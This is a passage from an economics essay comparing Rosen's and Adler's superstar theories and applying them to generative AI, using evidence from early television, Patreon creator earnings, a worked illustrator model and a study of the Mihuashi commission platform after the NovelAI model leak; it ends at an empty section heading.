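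In Rosen's model, a star with equally talented rivals would be poor, because any of them could take the whole market by charging slightly less. In Adler's model, the star can still be rich, because listeners want to discuss an artist with other people, and a cheaper rival with few listeners doesn't offer that. Adler adds that audiences tend to think less popular artists deserve their obscurity. Few people know the work of both the star and the rival equally well, which a fair comparison would require.

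Lex Borghans and Loek Groot have criticized both theories, arguing that cheap copying and differences in talent are not enough to make a star rich. Adler illustrates their argument with two artists and two customers. Each customer would pay up to $1 for artist A and $2 for artist B, and without copying each artist serves one customer at that price. Once copying is free, B could serve both customers, but A can undercut B by selling for almost nothing. B can therefore charge each customer only about $1, the difference in value. B still earns $2, and A earns nothing. B's share of the market has risen from two-thirds to all of it, but total income has fallen from $3 to $2.

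The result depends on the number of customers. With a thousand customers and the same two artists, B could earn about $1,000. But Borghans and Groot's version has as many artists as customers, so a larger market also has more competitors. They conclude that fans must stay loyal to whoever they know to be the best, even when a rival's lower price makes up for the difference in talent. Adler replies that such loyalty makes sense only if fans value popularity itself, which is Adler's own theory.

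Borghans and Groot also object that if many artists could become the star, they would all spend money on promotion and use up the prize. Adler answers that when there are many contenders, each has only a small chance of winning and will spend little. If a thousand equally talented singers compete for $10 million, each has an expected gain of $10,000 and won't spend more than that. The winner keeps at least $9.99 million. Together, though, the singers may spend the full $10 million, so the star can become rich while the group gains nothing.

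The two theories are difficult to test because talent is hard to measure separately from success. William Hamlen compared the record sales of 115 singers with the richness of their voices and found that sales rose proportionally far less than voice quality, contrary to Rosen's prediction. Schulze doubts that voice quality is the right measure for rock and folk, and gives the example of Bob Dylan.

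Kee Chung and Raymond Cox tried to do without a measure of talent. They found that between 1958 and 1989, the share of gold-record performers who had i gold records followed the formula 1/(i(i + 1)). Half had exactly one, a sixth had two and a twelfth had three. A random process produces the same pattern if each buyer is more likely to choose a record that many others have already bought. This process doesn't require talent, but Schulze notes that a preference for quality, combined with varied tastes, could also produce the pattern.

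The Queen Elizabeth piano competition provides clearer evidence of luck. Victor Ginsburgh and Jan van Ours found that the order in which pianists play, which the organizers assign at random, affects how they place, and that those who place well have more successful careers. Adler suggests that the result gives listeners a common artist to follow, but listeners may simply trust the judges.

Gergaud and Verardi (2021), in *Untalented but Successful?*, used the level printed on Pokémon trading cards as an unusually objective measure of talent, since it sums up each character's strength in the game. They analyzed prices for 188 cards in 2000 and 442 in 2002, controlling for rarity. Prices rose more and more steeply with level, but some weaker characters briefly sold for much more than their strength would justify. The results thus offer some support for both theories. However, in Rosen's basic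 model the price of a single item rises only in a straight line with talent, so the curve in card prices is closer to Perri's model. The cards also differ from digital songs because the manufacturer limited their supply.

### Equal talent without equal fame

The two accounts disagree most clearly about AI that can match a star's talent but not the star's fame. In Rosen's model, only the quality of the work matters, so AI music that is equally good and nearly free would remove the star's lead. In the film example, the better film could sell for $1 because it was 5 percent better, but it couldn't sell for anything if an equally good film were free. In Adler's model, the star would keep most of the $6 premium, because fans can't discuss an unknown AI song with their friends, however good it is.

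Both accounts are discouraging for unknown musicians, who would compete with free music of the same quality. Under Adler's theory, they would also be less likely to get a lucky start. If 990 AI acts joined ten equally talented human singers and listeners were just as willing to follow them, each singer's chance of becoming the star would drop from one in ten to one in a thousand. Researchers could help decide between the accounts by comparing famous and obscure artists whose work is equally good. If AI hurts the obscure ones but not the famous ones, Adler's account fits better.

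Adler's theory doesn't require the star to be human, so an AI act with a large enough early following should also be able to keep attracting more listeners. *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on AI and the creative economy, reports that so far such acts have reached the charts and earned money without becoming stars. It gives the example of Sienna Rose, an AI artist with millions of Spotify streams in late 2025. In May 2026, an AI-generated track replaced the singer Tyla at number one on Billboard's Afrobeats chart, but six weeks later it had left little cultural trace. Perhaps listeners do care whether a star is human, but an unusually large part of the track's streaming traffic was automated, so it may never have had the real early following that Adler's theory requires.

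## What television and online platforms did to performers' and creators' pay

Before television, successful American entertainers usually played to a few hundred people at a time. A local television show gave them an audience at least ten times as large for much the same work. Rosen's model predicts that pay then shifts toward the top earners. In *Technical Change and Superstar Effects* (2023), the economist Felix Koenig tested this by studying how the whole distribution of entertainers' pay changed when a station opened, so he did not have to measure talent.

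### Local stations and local stars

Early stations had to film live and close to their antennas, and shows relayed from other cities looked poor on screen. A new station therefore helped entertainers who lived nearby but not those in a similar city without one. The Federal Communications Commission, which licensed the stations, ranked places by fixed characteristics such as population, so a station's arrival didn't depend on how well local entertainers were doing. In 1948 the commission found an error in its model of how far signals traveled and stopped issuing licenses for four years, so some places that had been next in line had to wait. Local filming declined after 1956, when the videotape recorder let stations show programs made elsewhere.

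The data, described in a longer working-paper version (Koenig 2021), come from the censuses of 1940 to 1970 and cover actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers in 722 local labor markets. Koenig counted the entertainers whose wages put them in the top 1 percent of all American workers, a threshold of about $8,050 a year in the 1950 census. He divided this count by the average number of entertainers per market, not the number still working in each one, so that the top share wouldn't rise just because other entertainers had left.

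Each new television station raised the share of entertainers with top pay by about 4 percentage points, from about 4 percent. The number of entertainers earning between the 95th and 99th percentiles of American wages rose by about half, although that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. The number between the 90th and 95th percentiles rose by less. Jobs disappeared between the 25th and 90th percentiles, while the number of entertainers paid below the 25th grew.

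Koenig also estimated that the share of local entertainers' total pay going to the top 10 percent rose by about 26 percent, the share going to the top 1 percent rose by 57 percent, and the share going to the top 0.1 percent almost doubled. These figures are less certain because the census did not record exact wages above a ceiling, so Koenig had to estimate the highest incomes from a mathematical curve.

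Television also put some entertainers out of work. Signals reached many places that had no station, where people could watch the new shows but local performers could not appear in them. Employment of entertainers fell by about 13 percent in areas with a signal, though the fall could plausibly have been anywhere from about 1 to 25 percent. In an earlier version of the study, Koenig (2019) found that spending at ordinary entertainment events fell substantially while the most successful shows drew larger audiences.

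Entertainers' top pay didn't rise in the places that the freeze left without a station, and the share of top earners among doctors, engineers and managers didn't rise in the cities that got one. Both findings suggest that television, rather than a local boom, raised entertainers' pay. Those gains had vanished by the 1970 census, after filming moved to national centers. Korla Pandit, an organist who was a local favorite on the Los Angeles station KTLA, tried and failed to become a national star. By the 1960s he was reportedly teaching piano and playing at mall openings.

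Entertainers moving toward the stations could explain at most a quarter of the effect. The evidence is thinner for the years before television because census wage data begin in 1940. Koenig added tax data on actors and athletes from 1916 and found no significant earlier trend, but those estimates are very imprecise.

### Rosen's predictions and Baumol's vaudeville

Entertainers at the very top gained while others lower down lost jobs, as Rosen's model predicts when serving a larger audience gets cheaper and demand is inelastic. If television had mainly brought in new buyers, lesser entertainers should have gained too.

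Koenig traced 59 early television stars in the 1940 census and found that about 60 percent were already in the top tenth of earners. They could have owed that position to talent or to fame, so the study can't settle the argument between Rosen and Adler. Koenig also did not test Rosen's claim that small differences in talent produce large differences in pay.

Koenig does not expect every technology that widens a market to create superstars. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Testing the "superstar hypothesis"* (2023), Koenig said the effect requires workers to be imperfect substitutes for one another, which is true of comedians but not of every kind of work.

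Baumol had described a similar change in 2006, in an account he called impressionistic. He wrote that an audience in the low thousands used to be sensational, but mass media let stars routinely reach millions and perhaps made their work a thousand times more valuable. He expected lesser performers' fees to rise too, but much less, because producers could easily replace them. Koenig's results are bleaker, since many entertainers in the middle lost their jobs or moved into worse-paid ones.

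Baumol also worried about where performers would learn their craft. The Marx Brothers, W.C. Fields and other comedians had polished their acts by repeating them before live audiences in vaudeville, the touring American variety shows. Once people could watch stars on a screen, demand for second-tier shows disappeared, and performers lost that training. Television was not solely responsible for vaudeville's end, since cinema and radio had reached national audiences earlier. Baumol acknowledged that comedy clubs and cable channels gave beginners new places to perform, but doubted that they offered as much practice.

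### Creators' incomes after the internet

Digital tools and the internet widened creators' markets again, but the evidence on pay is much weaker than for television. Cuntz compared household incomes between 2002 and 2014 in seven countries, including the United States, Germany, Brazil and Mexico. Adjusted for economic growth, incomes in the whole population fell by about 1.5 percent a year, while incomes in creators' households showed no clear trend. Creators' households also did better than the whole population without that adjustment.

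Cuntz's study had no comparison group unaffected by the internet, so it cannot establish that the internet made artists richer. It also counted software developers, architects and advertising staff as creators, along with musicians and writers. Household income is a poor guide to creative income because it includes a partner's salary and government benefits.

Cuntz's other sources gave mixed results. In European surveys from around 2000 and 2009, creators' incomes followed the same trend as everyone else's. Among graduates of American art and music schools between 2010 and 2015, pay grew more slowly for those working in the arts than for those in other jobs. Inequality among creators showed no consistent trend across countries.

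German insurance records come closer to measuring creative income, because they cover only what artists earn from self-employed artistic work. The average insured musician earned €9,310 in 2002 and €13,675 in 2017, before adjusting for inflation. Average income for musicians in their first three years rose from €8,265 to €9,611, but showed no clear trend after inflation. The number of these beginners fell from 5,889 to 1,767 over the same period, while the total number of insured musicians rose from 31,640 to 52,226.

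The loss of low-paid beginners explains little of the increase in average income, which still rises from about €9,550 to €13,800 when beginners are excluded. Established musicians earned more, while far fewer new ones got started. The drop in newcomers is surprising if cheap recording equipment makes it easier to enter the profession, though some newcomers may not have joined the insurance scheme.

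### What fans pay on Patreon

Averages for a whole occupation can hide how a platform divides the money. On 99designs, designers compete for each job and the winner takes the fee. Research that Cuntz cites found that a few designers dominated most contests there and many never won any.

Patreon provides a larger sample of creators. Fans pay creators monthly through the site, usually for extra material. Patreon does little to help people discover creators, so most creators bring their fans from elsewhere. Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato (2026), in *"Rich-get-richer"?*, therefore used Patreon to compare the audiences that creators had built on different platforms. Their working paper (2025) gives figures for March 2018, 2021 and 2024. The figures cover creators who earned more than $10 that month and used either Patreon alone or Patreon and one social media platform.

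They measured inequality by fitting a power law to the upper part of each distribution. In a power law, the number of people who earn more than x is proportional to 1/xᵅ⁻¹, so a lower α makes very high incomes more common. Suppose 10,000 creators earn at least $100 a month. About 100 of them earn at least $10,000 a month if α is 2, about 250 if α is 1.8, and about 20 if α is 2.35.

| Platform creators used | α in 2024 | Median monthly earnings, all three years | Mean monthly earnings, all three years |
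|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 1.80 | $47 | $250 |
| Instagram | 1.84 | $59 | $226 |
| Twitch | 1.93 | $46 | $198 |
| Facebook | 1.94 | $47 | $149 |
| Patreon only | 2.24 | $57 | $278 |
| Twitter | 2.35 | $72 | $373 |

Strauss and colleagues conclude that the creator middle class is weaker where earnings are more concentrated. That pattern depends heavily on the last two rows. Among the other four platforms, Instagram has the second most concentrated earnings but the highest median. Twitter's mix of creators was also unusual, with 58 percent making adult material in 2024. On every platform, the median creator earned less from Patreon than most people need to live on for a week.

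Between 2021 and 2024, mean earnings among the Patreon-only creators rose from $287 to $307 while the median fell from $63 to $55. Earnings may have become more concentrated among the top creators. The number of these creators also grew from about 31,000 to 38,000, so low-earning newcomers may have pulled the median down.

Strauss and colleagues suggest that recommendation algorithms drive the inequality by sending viewers to creators who are already popular. In their simple model, each new view goes to a random creator with probability γ. Otherwise, creators attract it in proportion to the attention they already have, much as in Adler's account of stardom. The model gives

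α = 1 + 1/(1 − γ)

α is 3 if half the views are random and 2, its minimum, if none are. But α was below 2 on four of the six platforms, so this process alone can't explain earnings there. Perhaps popular creators' fans are also more willing to pay. In the published version, Strauss and colleagues allow that differences in willingness to pay, and in how many viewers become subscribers, may matter as much as algorithms.

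The data have other weaknesses. Creators with many paying fans were the most likely to keep their earnings private, so the researchers had to estimate many of the highest incomes from subscriber numbers and other information. The Patreon data also exclude income from advertising and sponsorship, which often bring in more money than Patreon does.

### Wider reach and cheaper production

Television and online platforms let one piece of work reach more people. Generative AI mainly makes new works cheaper to produce. Anyone with a phone could already hear a song before AI, so AI adds little to its potential audience. Automatic dubbing, however, can help a film or video reach people who speak other languages. Commissioned work is the exception, because illustrators who draw faster can serve more clients.

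Television stations still needed performers, but they paid stars more only where they competed for them. Koenig found that the share of entertainers with top pay rose sharply in markets with several stations and barely rose in markets with only one, including those where the freeze had kept a second station out. A company that sells AI-made music doesn't have to bid against other companies for singers.

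Cheap digital recording is a closer precedent for AI than television is. According to figures Cuntz collected, releasing a new artist's album once cost about $1 million, whereas a musician can now record at home and put a song on iTunes for about $10, though promoting it remains difficult. The economists Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel argue that because nobody can reliably predict which songs will succeed, more attempts produce more good ones. Home recording still required a musician to write and perform each song, but AI can now do that work too.

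## What the two models predict when AI enters

Television changed entertainers' pay mainly by widening their audiences. Generative AI can change creative incomes in four ways, and a single product can do several at once. It can help less skilled creators make better work, so that somebody who draws badly can sell good portraits. It can compete with creators' work by supplying acceptable substitutes at almost no cost. It can help one creator reach more buyers by dubbing a film, translating a novel or narrating audiobooks in an actor's licensed voice. It can also add so many new works to a market that each gets a smaller share of people's attention.

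### Five illustrators and twelve clients

A simplified version of Rosen's model shows how different the results can be. In a small market, one illustrator has a talent (q) of 4 and four others have a talent of 2. Each month twelve clients need one picture each, and they pay $1,000 per unit of quality (v = 1, in thousands of dollars). The stronger illustrator therefore charges $4,000 a picture and the weaker ones charge $2,000. Each extra commission costs more than the last because it means hiring more help, so the stronger illustrator takes four commissions a month and the others take two each. Half the revenue covers costs, which leaves an income of v²q²/2, or $8,000 a month for the stronger illustrator and $2,000 for each of the others.

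Suppose a free image generator makes pictures with a quality of 1. Clients will pay an illustrator only for quality above that, so every price falls by $1,000. The stronger illustrator completes three commissions at $3,000 and earns $4,500. The weaker ones complete one each at $1,000 and earn $500, and the other five clients use the generator. Illustrators can still charge for their work only because each client needs just one picture, so several free pictures can't replace a better one.

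Suppose instead that AI is a tool that raises everyone's quality to at least 3. It does nothing for the stronger illustrator, but the other four now do better work and want three commissions each. At the old prices the five would offer 16 pictures to 12 clients, so v has to fall by a quarter. The weaker illustrators then charge $2,250 per picture and earn about $2,500 each, more than before. The stronger one charges $3,000 and earns $4,500.

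The stronger illustrator loses $3,500 in both cases. The amounts match by coincidence, but we should expect a loss either way. Autor (2026) explains in *Superstars and Mediocrities* that in models that match workers to jobs by quality, pay depends on the quality of those ranked below. The stronger illustrator's pictures are as good as ever, but clients now have a better alternative. We can tell which kind of AI has arrived from the other illustrators' incomes. The stronger illustrator used to earn four times as much as a weaker one, and now earns nine times as much if AI is a rival but only 1.8 times as much if it is a tool.

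A tool that improves the work of weak illustrators can also improve the work of people who have never sold a picture. If eight of them reach a quality of 3 and join the market, v falls to 0.3. Everyone at that quality then earns about $400, and the stronger illustrator earns $720. The ratio between those incomes is still 1.8, because it depends only on quality. The $400 is less than the weaker illustrators earned against the free generator. Incomes have become much more equal, but all five original illustrators earn far less.

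Newcomers would normally stop joining sooner. If they could earn $1,000 a month for the same effort elsewhere, only about three would join before income at quality 3 fell to that amount. The stronger illustrator would then earn about $1,800. Once entry is this easy, pay in other jobs sets illustrators' pay, much as it does in Baumol's model. People like Throsby's artists, who accept less for work they enjoy, would push that pay lower.

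AI that widens only one creator's reach raises that creator's income relative to the others'. Suppose the stronger illustrator has an AI model trained on their own drawings, which halves their cost of serving any given number of clients. If the market still has the same twelve clients, v again falls by a quarter. The stronger illustrator serves six of them and earns $9,000, while each of the others earns $1,125. If AI translation also brings in four foreign clients who bought no pictures before, v stays at 1, and the stronger illustrator earns $16,000 while each of the others still earns $2,000. But if those clients used to hire illustrators in their own country, those illustrators lose income, as entertainers did in places that received television signals but had no station.

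Finally, suppose AI pictures clutter the market so much that finding an illustrator takes $1,000 worth of a client's time. Illustrators have to cut their prices by that amount, and they earn $4,500 and $500, just as they did against the free generator. The search cost works like s in Rosen's model, the fixed cost of going to a concert, and hurts the weaker sellers most. If clients already know the stronger illustrator's name and don't need to search, that illustrator still earns $8,000, 16 times as much as the others.

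| | Each weaker illustrator | Stronger illustrator | Stronger illustrator's share of all income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $2,000 | $8,000 | 50% |
| Free rival of quality 1 | $500 | $4,500 | 69% |
| Tool lifts the four to quality 3 | $2,530 | $4,500 | 31% |
| Same tool, eight newcomers | $405 | $720 | 13% |
| Stronger illustrator's costs halve, same clients | $1,125 | $9,000 | 67% |
| Stronger illustrator's costs halve, four new clients | $2,000 | $16,000 | 67% |
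| Clutter, every client has to search | $500 | $4,500 | 69% |

### Who gains when the work gets easier

In the example, illustrators lose from a tool only because more good pictures come onto the market. A tool can also weaken their bargaining position. *The Commoditization of Labor* (Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2026) studies commoditization, in which new technology simplifies a job so much that buyers of labor come to treat workers as interchangeable.

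In their model, a worker's output is

A = zˢω¹⁻ˢ

where z is the quality of the firm's technology, ω is how well the worker suits the job, and s is the share of tasks that the firm has standardized, so that anyone can do them equally well. If s is 0.5, a worker who suits the job four times as well as another produces twice as much. If s is 0.9, the better worker produces only 15 percent more. A firm in that position has little reason to be picky. It can fill a vacancy quickly, so it doesn't need to offer high pay to attract good candidates.

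Fukui and colleagues prove that when a firm has very good technology and has already standardized much of its work, further standardization raises output per worker and lowers the average wage. It also makes the firm's jobs easier for workers to find. Standardization differs from automation because the firm still needs a person for every task.

The result also depends on differences between firms. If all firms are identical and all of them standardize, workers' share of output doesn't change, because McDonald's can threaten to replace a worker but the worker can also threaten to go to Burger King. The model assumes that a job is expensive to create and keeps its value when a worker leaves, like a machine that needs a new operator. When Fukui and colleagues drop the assumption that an empty job keeps its value, standardization lowers output per worker and raises workers' share of it. In *Discussion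 of "The Commoditization of Labor"*, Kim (2026) questions how well this assumption fits real workplaces and asks for direct evidence that firms have standardized more over time.

Fukui and colleagues use a simulation to estimate the size of the effect. They set the cost of standardizing so that the model matches the growth since 1980 in the share of Americans who work for firms with at least 10,000 employees. At that cost, wages at those firms fall by about 8 percent while output per worker rises by more than 25 percent. The model describes employees in general, with shops, warehouses and restaurants as the main examples, and isn't about artists or AI.

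A video game studio with staff artists fits the assumptions fairly well. When an artist quits, the position remains, and a studio whose image model draws in the house style can fill it with almost anyone. A client who wants one book cover fits less well, because posting a request on a freelance site costs almost nothing. Freelancers could still lose bargaining power if clients put more weight on price. Researchers have tested this on those sites.

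Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, start from a similar idea but reach a much more optimistic result. In their model, AI simplifies tasks, which lets less skilled workers into jobs that were closed to them. But firms compete for workers and pay them the full value of what they add. Under the middle of three scenarios for AI progress, the ratio of the 90th percentile wage to the 10th falls by 24 percent, and average wages rise by 28 percent. When the model includes the cost of learning to use AI, which is highest for less skilled workers, the ratio falls by 15 percent and average wages barely rise.

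These figures are simulations too. Althoff and Reichardt estimated their model from American workers' careers, but relied on language models to rate what AI could do to each task. Their result for the average worker is also a poor guide to any single occupation. The occupations that gain the most workers are often those whose relative wages fall the most, so illustrators could be worse off even if most people gain. In *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026) use the term "productivity–scarcity race" for the opposing effects of higher output and a growing pool of entrants. In the market of five illustrators, the weaker ones earn more with AI if nobody else enters, but much less if eight newcomers do.

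### Equal skills and unequal assets

Even if AI makes workers more equal, it may make the owners of their companies less equal. Meng and Chen (2026), in an earlier version of *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, modeled the two effects together. They assume that AI adds the same amount to everyone's output. If two writers produce 2 and 4 pages a day and AI adds 2 pages to each, they produce 4 and 6, so the faster writer's lead shrinks from 100 percent to 50 percent. Meng and Chen prove that relative differences in output always shrink under this assumption. If AI doubled both writers' output instead, the lead would stay at 100 percent.

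Companies differ in their assets, such as data, computing power and the know-how to use AI well. In the model, profit is proportional to those assets raised to an exponent, which Meng and Chen estimate AI increases from 0.32 to 0.72. A company with ten times the assets of another would go from earning about twice as much profit to about five times as much. If companies share part of their profits with employees, pay at the largest companies also rises relative to pay at other companies.

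Meng and Chen prove that the power rises only if production with AI depends more on such assets than older methods do. If good AI is cheap and open to everyone, the power falls and companies become more equal. They also derive the condition under which overall wage inequality rises, but they can't tell from the mathematics alone whether the real economy meets it. Their central estimate is a tiny increase of 0.005 in the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1. That figure was one of the six targets they fitted the model to, and when they removed it, the model produced a small decrease. The increase also becomes a decrease if a 10 percent rise in profit raises pay by 1.6 percent instead of the assumed 2 percent.

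The effect on illustrators depends mainly on who owns the best image models. Freely available models such as Stable Diffusion favor equality. If illustrators instead have to rent the best tools from a few companies, their incomes could become more equal while a growing share of clients' spending goes to those companies. Data on illustrators' incomes alone would show the equality and the smaller total, but not where the money went.

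Other models give reason to doubt that AI helps weaker workers. In Hidalgo-Pérez (2026), *The AI-Driven Skill Premium*, people need expertise to catch the software's mistakes. Below a certain level of expertise, checking takes more work than AI saves, so novices lose and experts gain. The ratio of expert to novice wages rises from 1.33 to 2.12 within ten years. This too is a simulation, and Hidalgo-Pérez set the level of expertise at which AI starts to pay off to match an earlier experiment. The model assumes that checking takes less work where mistakes are easy to see. That makes the forecast that AI lifts weaker workers more plausible for pictures, where anyone can spot a hand with six fingers, than for technical writing.

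A tool might also narrow the gap at first and widen it later. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, sufficiently capable AI eventually splits its users into separate groups by skill. Skilled users check what the software produces and keep learning, while weaker ones rely on it too much and lose their skills. Clients who judge only the finished picture may not care if the software is good enough to hide the difference.

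### The vanishing middle

The free generator in the example takes customers from all five illustrators but leaves each with some income. In *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) go further and predict that creators in the middle will disappear. In their model, AI can produce anything up to a fixed quality limit at almost no cost, while the cost of human work rises steeply with quality. Work just above the limit would earn a small premium over AI work but take much more effort. Creators who could make it earn more by selling AI work instead, so nobody produces work at that level.

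The proof takes prices as given and assumes that they rise faster and faster as quality increases. But if almost anyone can produce and sell work at AI's quality limit at almost no cost, competition should drive its price down until it brings little profit. Creators would then have less reason to switch.

In the market of five illustrators, the middle could also disappear because illustrators leave for other jobs. An illustrator with a talent of q who competes with a free generator of quality 1 earns (q − 1)²/2 thousand dollars. If other jobs pay $1,000 for the same effort, only illustrators with a talent of at least 2.4 stay. Clients can then get free pictures of quality 1 or pictures of quality 2.4 or more, but nothing in between. If other jobs pay $2,000, the gap extends to 3. Rising pay elsewhere, which drives cost disease, therefore widens the gap, unless some illustrators stay because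 they love the work.

Zhang and Zhang also simulated a market with 50 human creators, three AI models and 1,000 consumers. The number of human creators fell almost to zero before recovering to about 18 percent of the original number, and the survivors had moved from technical skill toward creativity. Neither result is a forecast, because Zhang and Zhang searched for settings in which some creators would survive and assumed that AI would improve much more slowly in creativity than in technical skill. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment with prose gives reason to doubt that assumption.

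In a separate calculation that leaves out change over time, AI mostly served people who hadn't been buying. The share of consumers who bought something rose from 14 to 48 percent, while the share who bought human work fell only from 14.4 to 12.8 percent. Human creators also cut their prices by 14 percent, so their combined revenue fell by about 23 percent. Zhang and Zhang report that the average price fell by 72 percent, but the prices and market shares they give imply about 42 percent.

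If AI keeps improving, even the best creators may lose their income. Once the free generator in the example reaches a quality of 3, the weaker illustrators have no customers and the stronger one earns $500. At a quality of 4, nobody earns anything. The top illustrator's share of income rises to 100 percent just before total income falls to zero. A study that ended early would find a growing superstar effect, even though the longer trend was falling income. Under Adler's account of fame, a famous illustrator could still keep clients who care who made the picture.

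AI work can dilute creative workers' incomes even if it isn't good. Suppose a streaming service divides $1,000 among 100 songs that people play equally often, so each earns $10. Then 900 AI songs arrive, and each gets a tenth as many plays as a human song. If listeners don't play more music overall, each human song now earns $5.26. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) describes a similar process in the book market, where the sheer number of AI titles took revenue and top sales ranks from other books.

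In the streaming example, every human song loses the same percentage, so the top share among human musicians doesn't change. It would rise if listeners tired of searching and returned to names they knew. It could fall if AI songs took chart places that had helped hits grow. Zhang and Zhang add that clutter can leave society worse off, even as prices fall, because everyone has to search harder. However, they set the strength of that effect high enough to produce the result.

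### Predictions for each kind of AI

Cost disease also predicts that whatever people still do themselves will make up more of the cost and grow more expensive as wages rise elsewhere. Wong (2026), in *The Skill Content of AI*, finds a version of this effect in a model where AI learns from data that contain no first-hand experience. As AI gets cheaper, the wage for skills based on such experience rises. This result is about wages, but an artist's income also depends on how many hours of that work clients will buy.

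The predictions below assume that nothing else changes. If top earners' share of income falls and the number of sellers rises, that would suggest AI is acting as a tool. A rise in their share with fewer human sellers would suggest it is acting as a rival. Clutter can affect incomes in the same way as a rival, but the number of works also surges. When AI enters in several ways at once, the effects can offset one another, so a small change in average income may hide large gains and losses.

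| How AI enters | Prices | Number of sellers | Top share | Median income | Human part that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that lifts weaker creators | Fall for work of a given quality | Rises | Falls | Rises at first, falls if many newcomers enter | Briefing and judgment make up more of the cost; their pay keeps up with other wages only if newcomers can't do them as well |
| Rival that sells acceptable work | Fall, by the largest percentage for simple work | Falls, counting only people | Rises until AI matches the best creators | Falls, though it may seem to rise if low earners leave | Work that AI can't match becomes relatively expensive, and some buyers give it up |
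| Wider reach for one creator | Fall if buyers are the same, hold steady if they are new | Falls, perhaps mostly in the markets newly reached | Rises | Falls or stays the same | The original performance takes as long as ever and makes up more of the cost of each dubbed or translated version |
| Many more works | Fall for work that is hard to find; revenue per work falls | Rises, counting people who sell AI work | Rises if buyers return to familiar names, otherwise unclear | Falls | Promotion and personal recommendation make up more of the cost of selling a work |

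## Illustrators who work on commission

In October 2022, a leak suddenly made an image generator available for free to customers who had been ordering pictures one at a time. This was close to a real version of the market of five illustrators. Zhang and colleagues used the leak to study Mihuashi, China's leading platform for commissioned art. A customer there posts an order with a category, a description and a budget range, such as 50 to 200 yuan (about $7 to $29). Interested artists respond, and the customer picks one and pays when the picture is finished. The platform keeps 5 percent.

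The leaked model came from NovelAI, which had trained Stable Diffusion further on anime pictures and opened its generator to subscribers on October 3. Three days later, hackers broke into the company's server and released the model and its code, so anyone could run it at home for free. Few people in China had used image generators before then, because the country had no provider of its own and language, payment and policy restrictions kept people from using foreign ones.

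Zhang and colleagues compared two kinds of orders, week by week, from January 2022 to February 2023. The affected group was tachie, full-body drawings of a standing character, the kind of image NovelAI's model produced. The comparison group was wallpaper, such as livestream backgrounds, because the researchers thought the model was unlikely to make elaborate scenes. They collected 197,068 orders from the whole platform, but their weekly averages imply that only about 15,600 were for tachie or wallpaper.

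### Three percentages that don't fit together

According to the paper, the leak cut the average price of a tachie by 64 percent, raised the number of orders by 121 percent and raised revenue by 56 percent. These figures can't all be right. If customers pay 36 percent of the old price for 2.21 times as many pictures, revenue falls by 20 percent.

Zhang and colleagues estimated changes in the logarithm of each quantity and mistakenly read the results as percentages. That works for small changes, since a log change of 0.05 is a rise of about 5 percent, but not for large ones. A log change of x multiplies a quantity by eˣ, so a log change of 1.21 means that orders more than tripled.

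| | Estimated log change | Percentage in the paper | Correct percentage | Correct percentage, completed orders only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | −0.643 | −64% | −47% | −39% |
| Number of orders | 1.21 | +121% | +235% | +223% |
| Revenue | 0.567 | +56% | +76% | +97% |

The corrected figures are consistent with each other, because 0.526 times 3.35 is 1.76. Price falls less and revenue rises more than in the published result, so the corrected result is more favorable to artists.

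The last column matters because artists completed only about a third of the orders customers posted. Even for completed orders, "price" means the bottom of the customer's budget range, since the data don't include the final payment. For all orders, the bottom of the range averaged 844 yuan and the top 2,238, so actual payments could have moved quite differently from this measure.

Dividing the log change in orders by the log change in price gives an apparent price elasticity of about 1.9, or 2.4 for completed orders. But the mix of orders changed too, so these figures don't isolate how buyers respond when the same thing gets cheaper. They therefore don't establish the elastic demand that lets cheaper production raise incomes in Rosen's model.

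Suppose customers used to place 100 orders at 1,000 yuan each. Under the corrected estimates, there would now be 335 orders at an average of about 526 yuan. The original 100 orders could still be priced at 1,000 yuan each, with the average pulled down only by 235 new orders at about 325 yuan each.

Something like this may have happened. The growth came mainly from personal orders, which customers are not allowed to use commercially. Prices for commercial orders fell by only an estimated 9 percent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that private customers had already wanted pictures but couldn't afford them, and that they were satisfied with quality that companies would have rejected.

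### What happened to wallpaper

The results for commercial orders also raise a problem with the comparison group, wallpaper orders. According to the paper, commercial tachie orders stayed roughly stable after the leak, yet its estimates show a rise of 48 percent in their number and 34 percent in revenue. Difference-in-differences shows a gain for an unchanged group only if the comparison group has fallen. If commercial orders stayed exactly level, wallpaper orders must have dropped by about a third and wallpaper revenue by about a quarter.

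On that assumption, revenue from tachie grew by only about 31 percent, and the decline in wallpaper accounts for the rest of the estimated 76 percent. Crediting AI with the whole 76 percent is right if demand for all art was slumping that winter, but not if customers switched from wallpaper to tachie or AI took work from wallpaper artists. The last two explanations are both plausible, especially that AI took work, since Stable Diffusion could already make landscapes and interiors.

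The estimate for personal orders is odd as well. It implies a nineteenfold increase, or about 130 more orders a week, so customers had been posting only seven or eight a week before the leak. The rise is so steep that something besides AI may have changed, such as how Mihuashi labeled licenses, though the paper mentions no such change.

The paper's measures of statistical uncertainty don't help with this. They are almost exactly zero because they are based on only two categories, too few to show how much such markets vary by chance. A popular new anime game released that autumn, for example, would have looked like an effect of AI.

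### Who received the money

Artists who had registered on Mihuashi before the leak won 97 percent of completed orders and 98 percent of the revenue afterward. Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing artists got most of the benefit and that newcomers with AI did not take over. Their conclusion about newcomers is sound for the five months they studied. Existing artists did get most of the benefit as a group, but the paper doesn't show how the money was distributed among them.

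As in the earlier example of five illustrators, average income could have risen while most artists earned less. A few might have used AI to take on many cheap orders while the rest lost customers. Or everyone might have gained. To tell whether typical artists earned more or the gains went to a few, researchers would need each artist's earnings before and after the leak.

They would also need to know who used AI and how long the work took. The average completed order brought in 39 percent less, so artists had to finish it in 39 percent less time to earn as much per hour. Artists who filled simpler orders with AI's help may have managed that easily. Someone drawing the same picture by hand at the new average price would take a large pay cut.

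All of this happened with a very early tool, NovelAI's model, which could make a picture in seconds but couldn't make a small correction when the customer asked for one. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is one reason customers still needed artists. Current image generators edit pictures on request, so a customer who would have hired an artist in 2022 to fix an AI drawing can now often fix it without one. The growth on Mihuashi is therefore weak evidence about how image generators affect illustrators today.

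### What artists report

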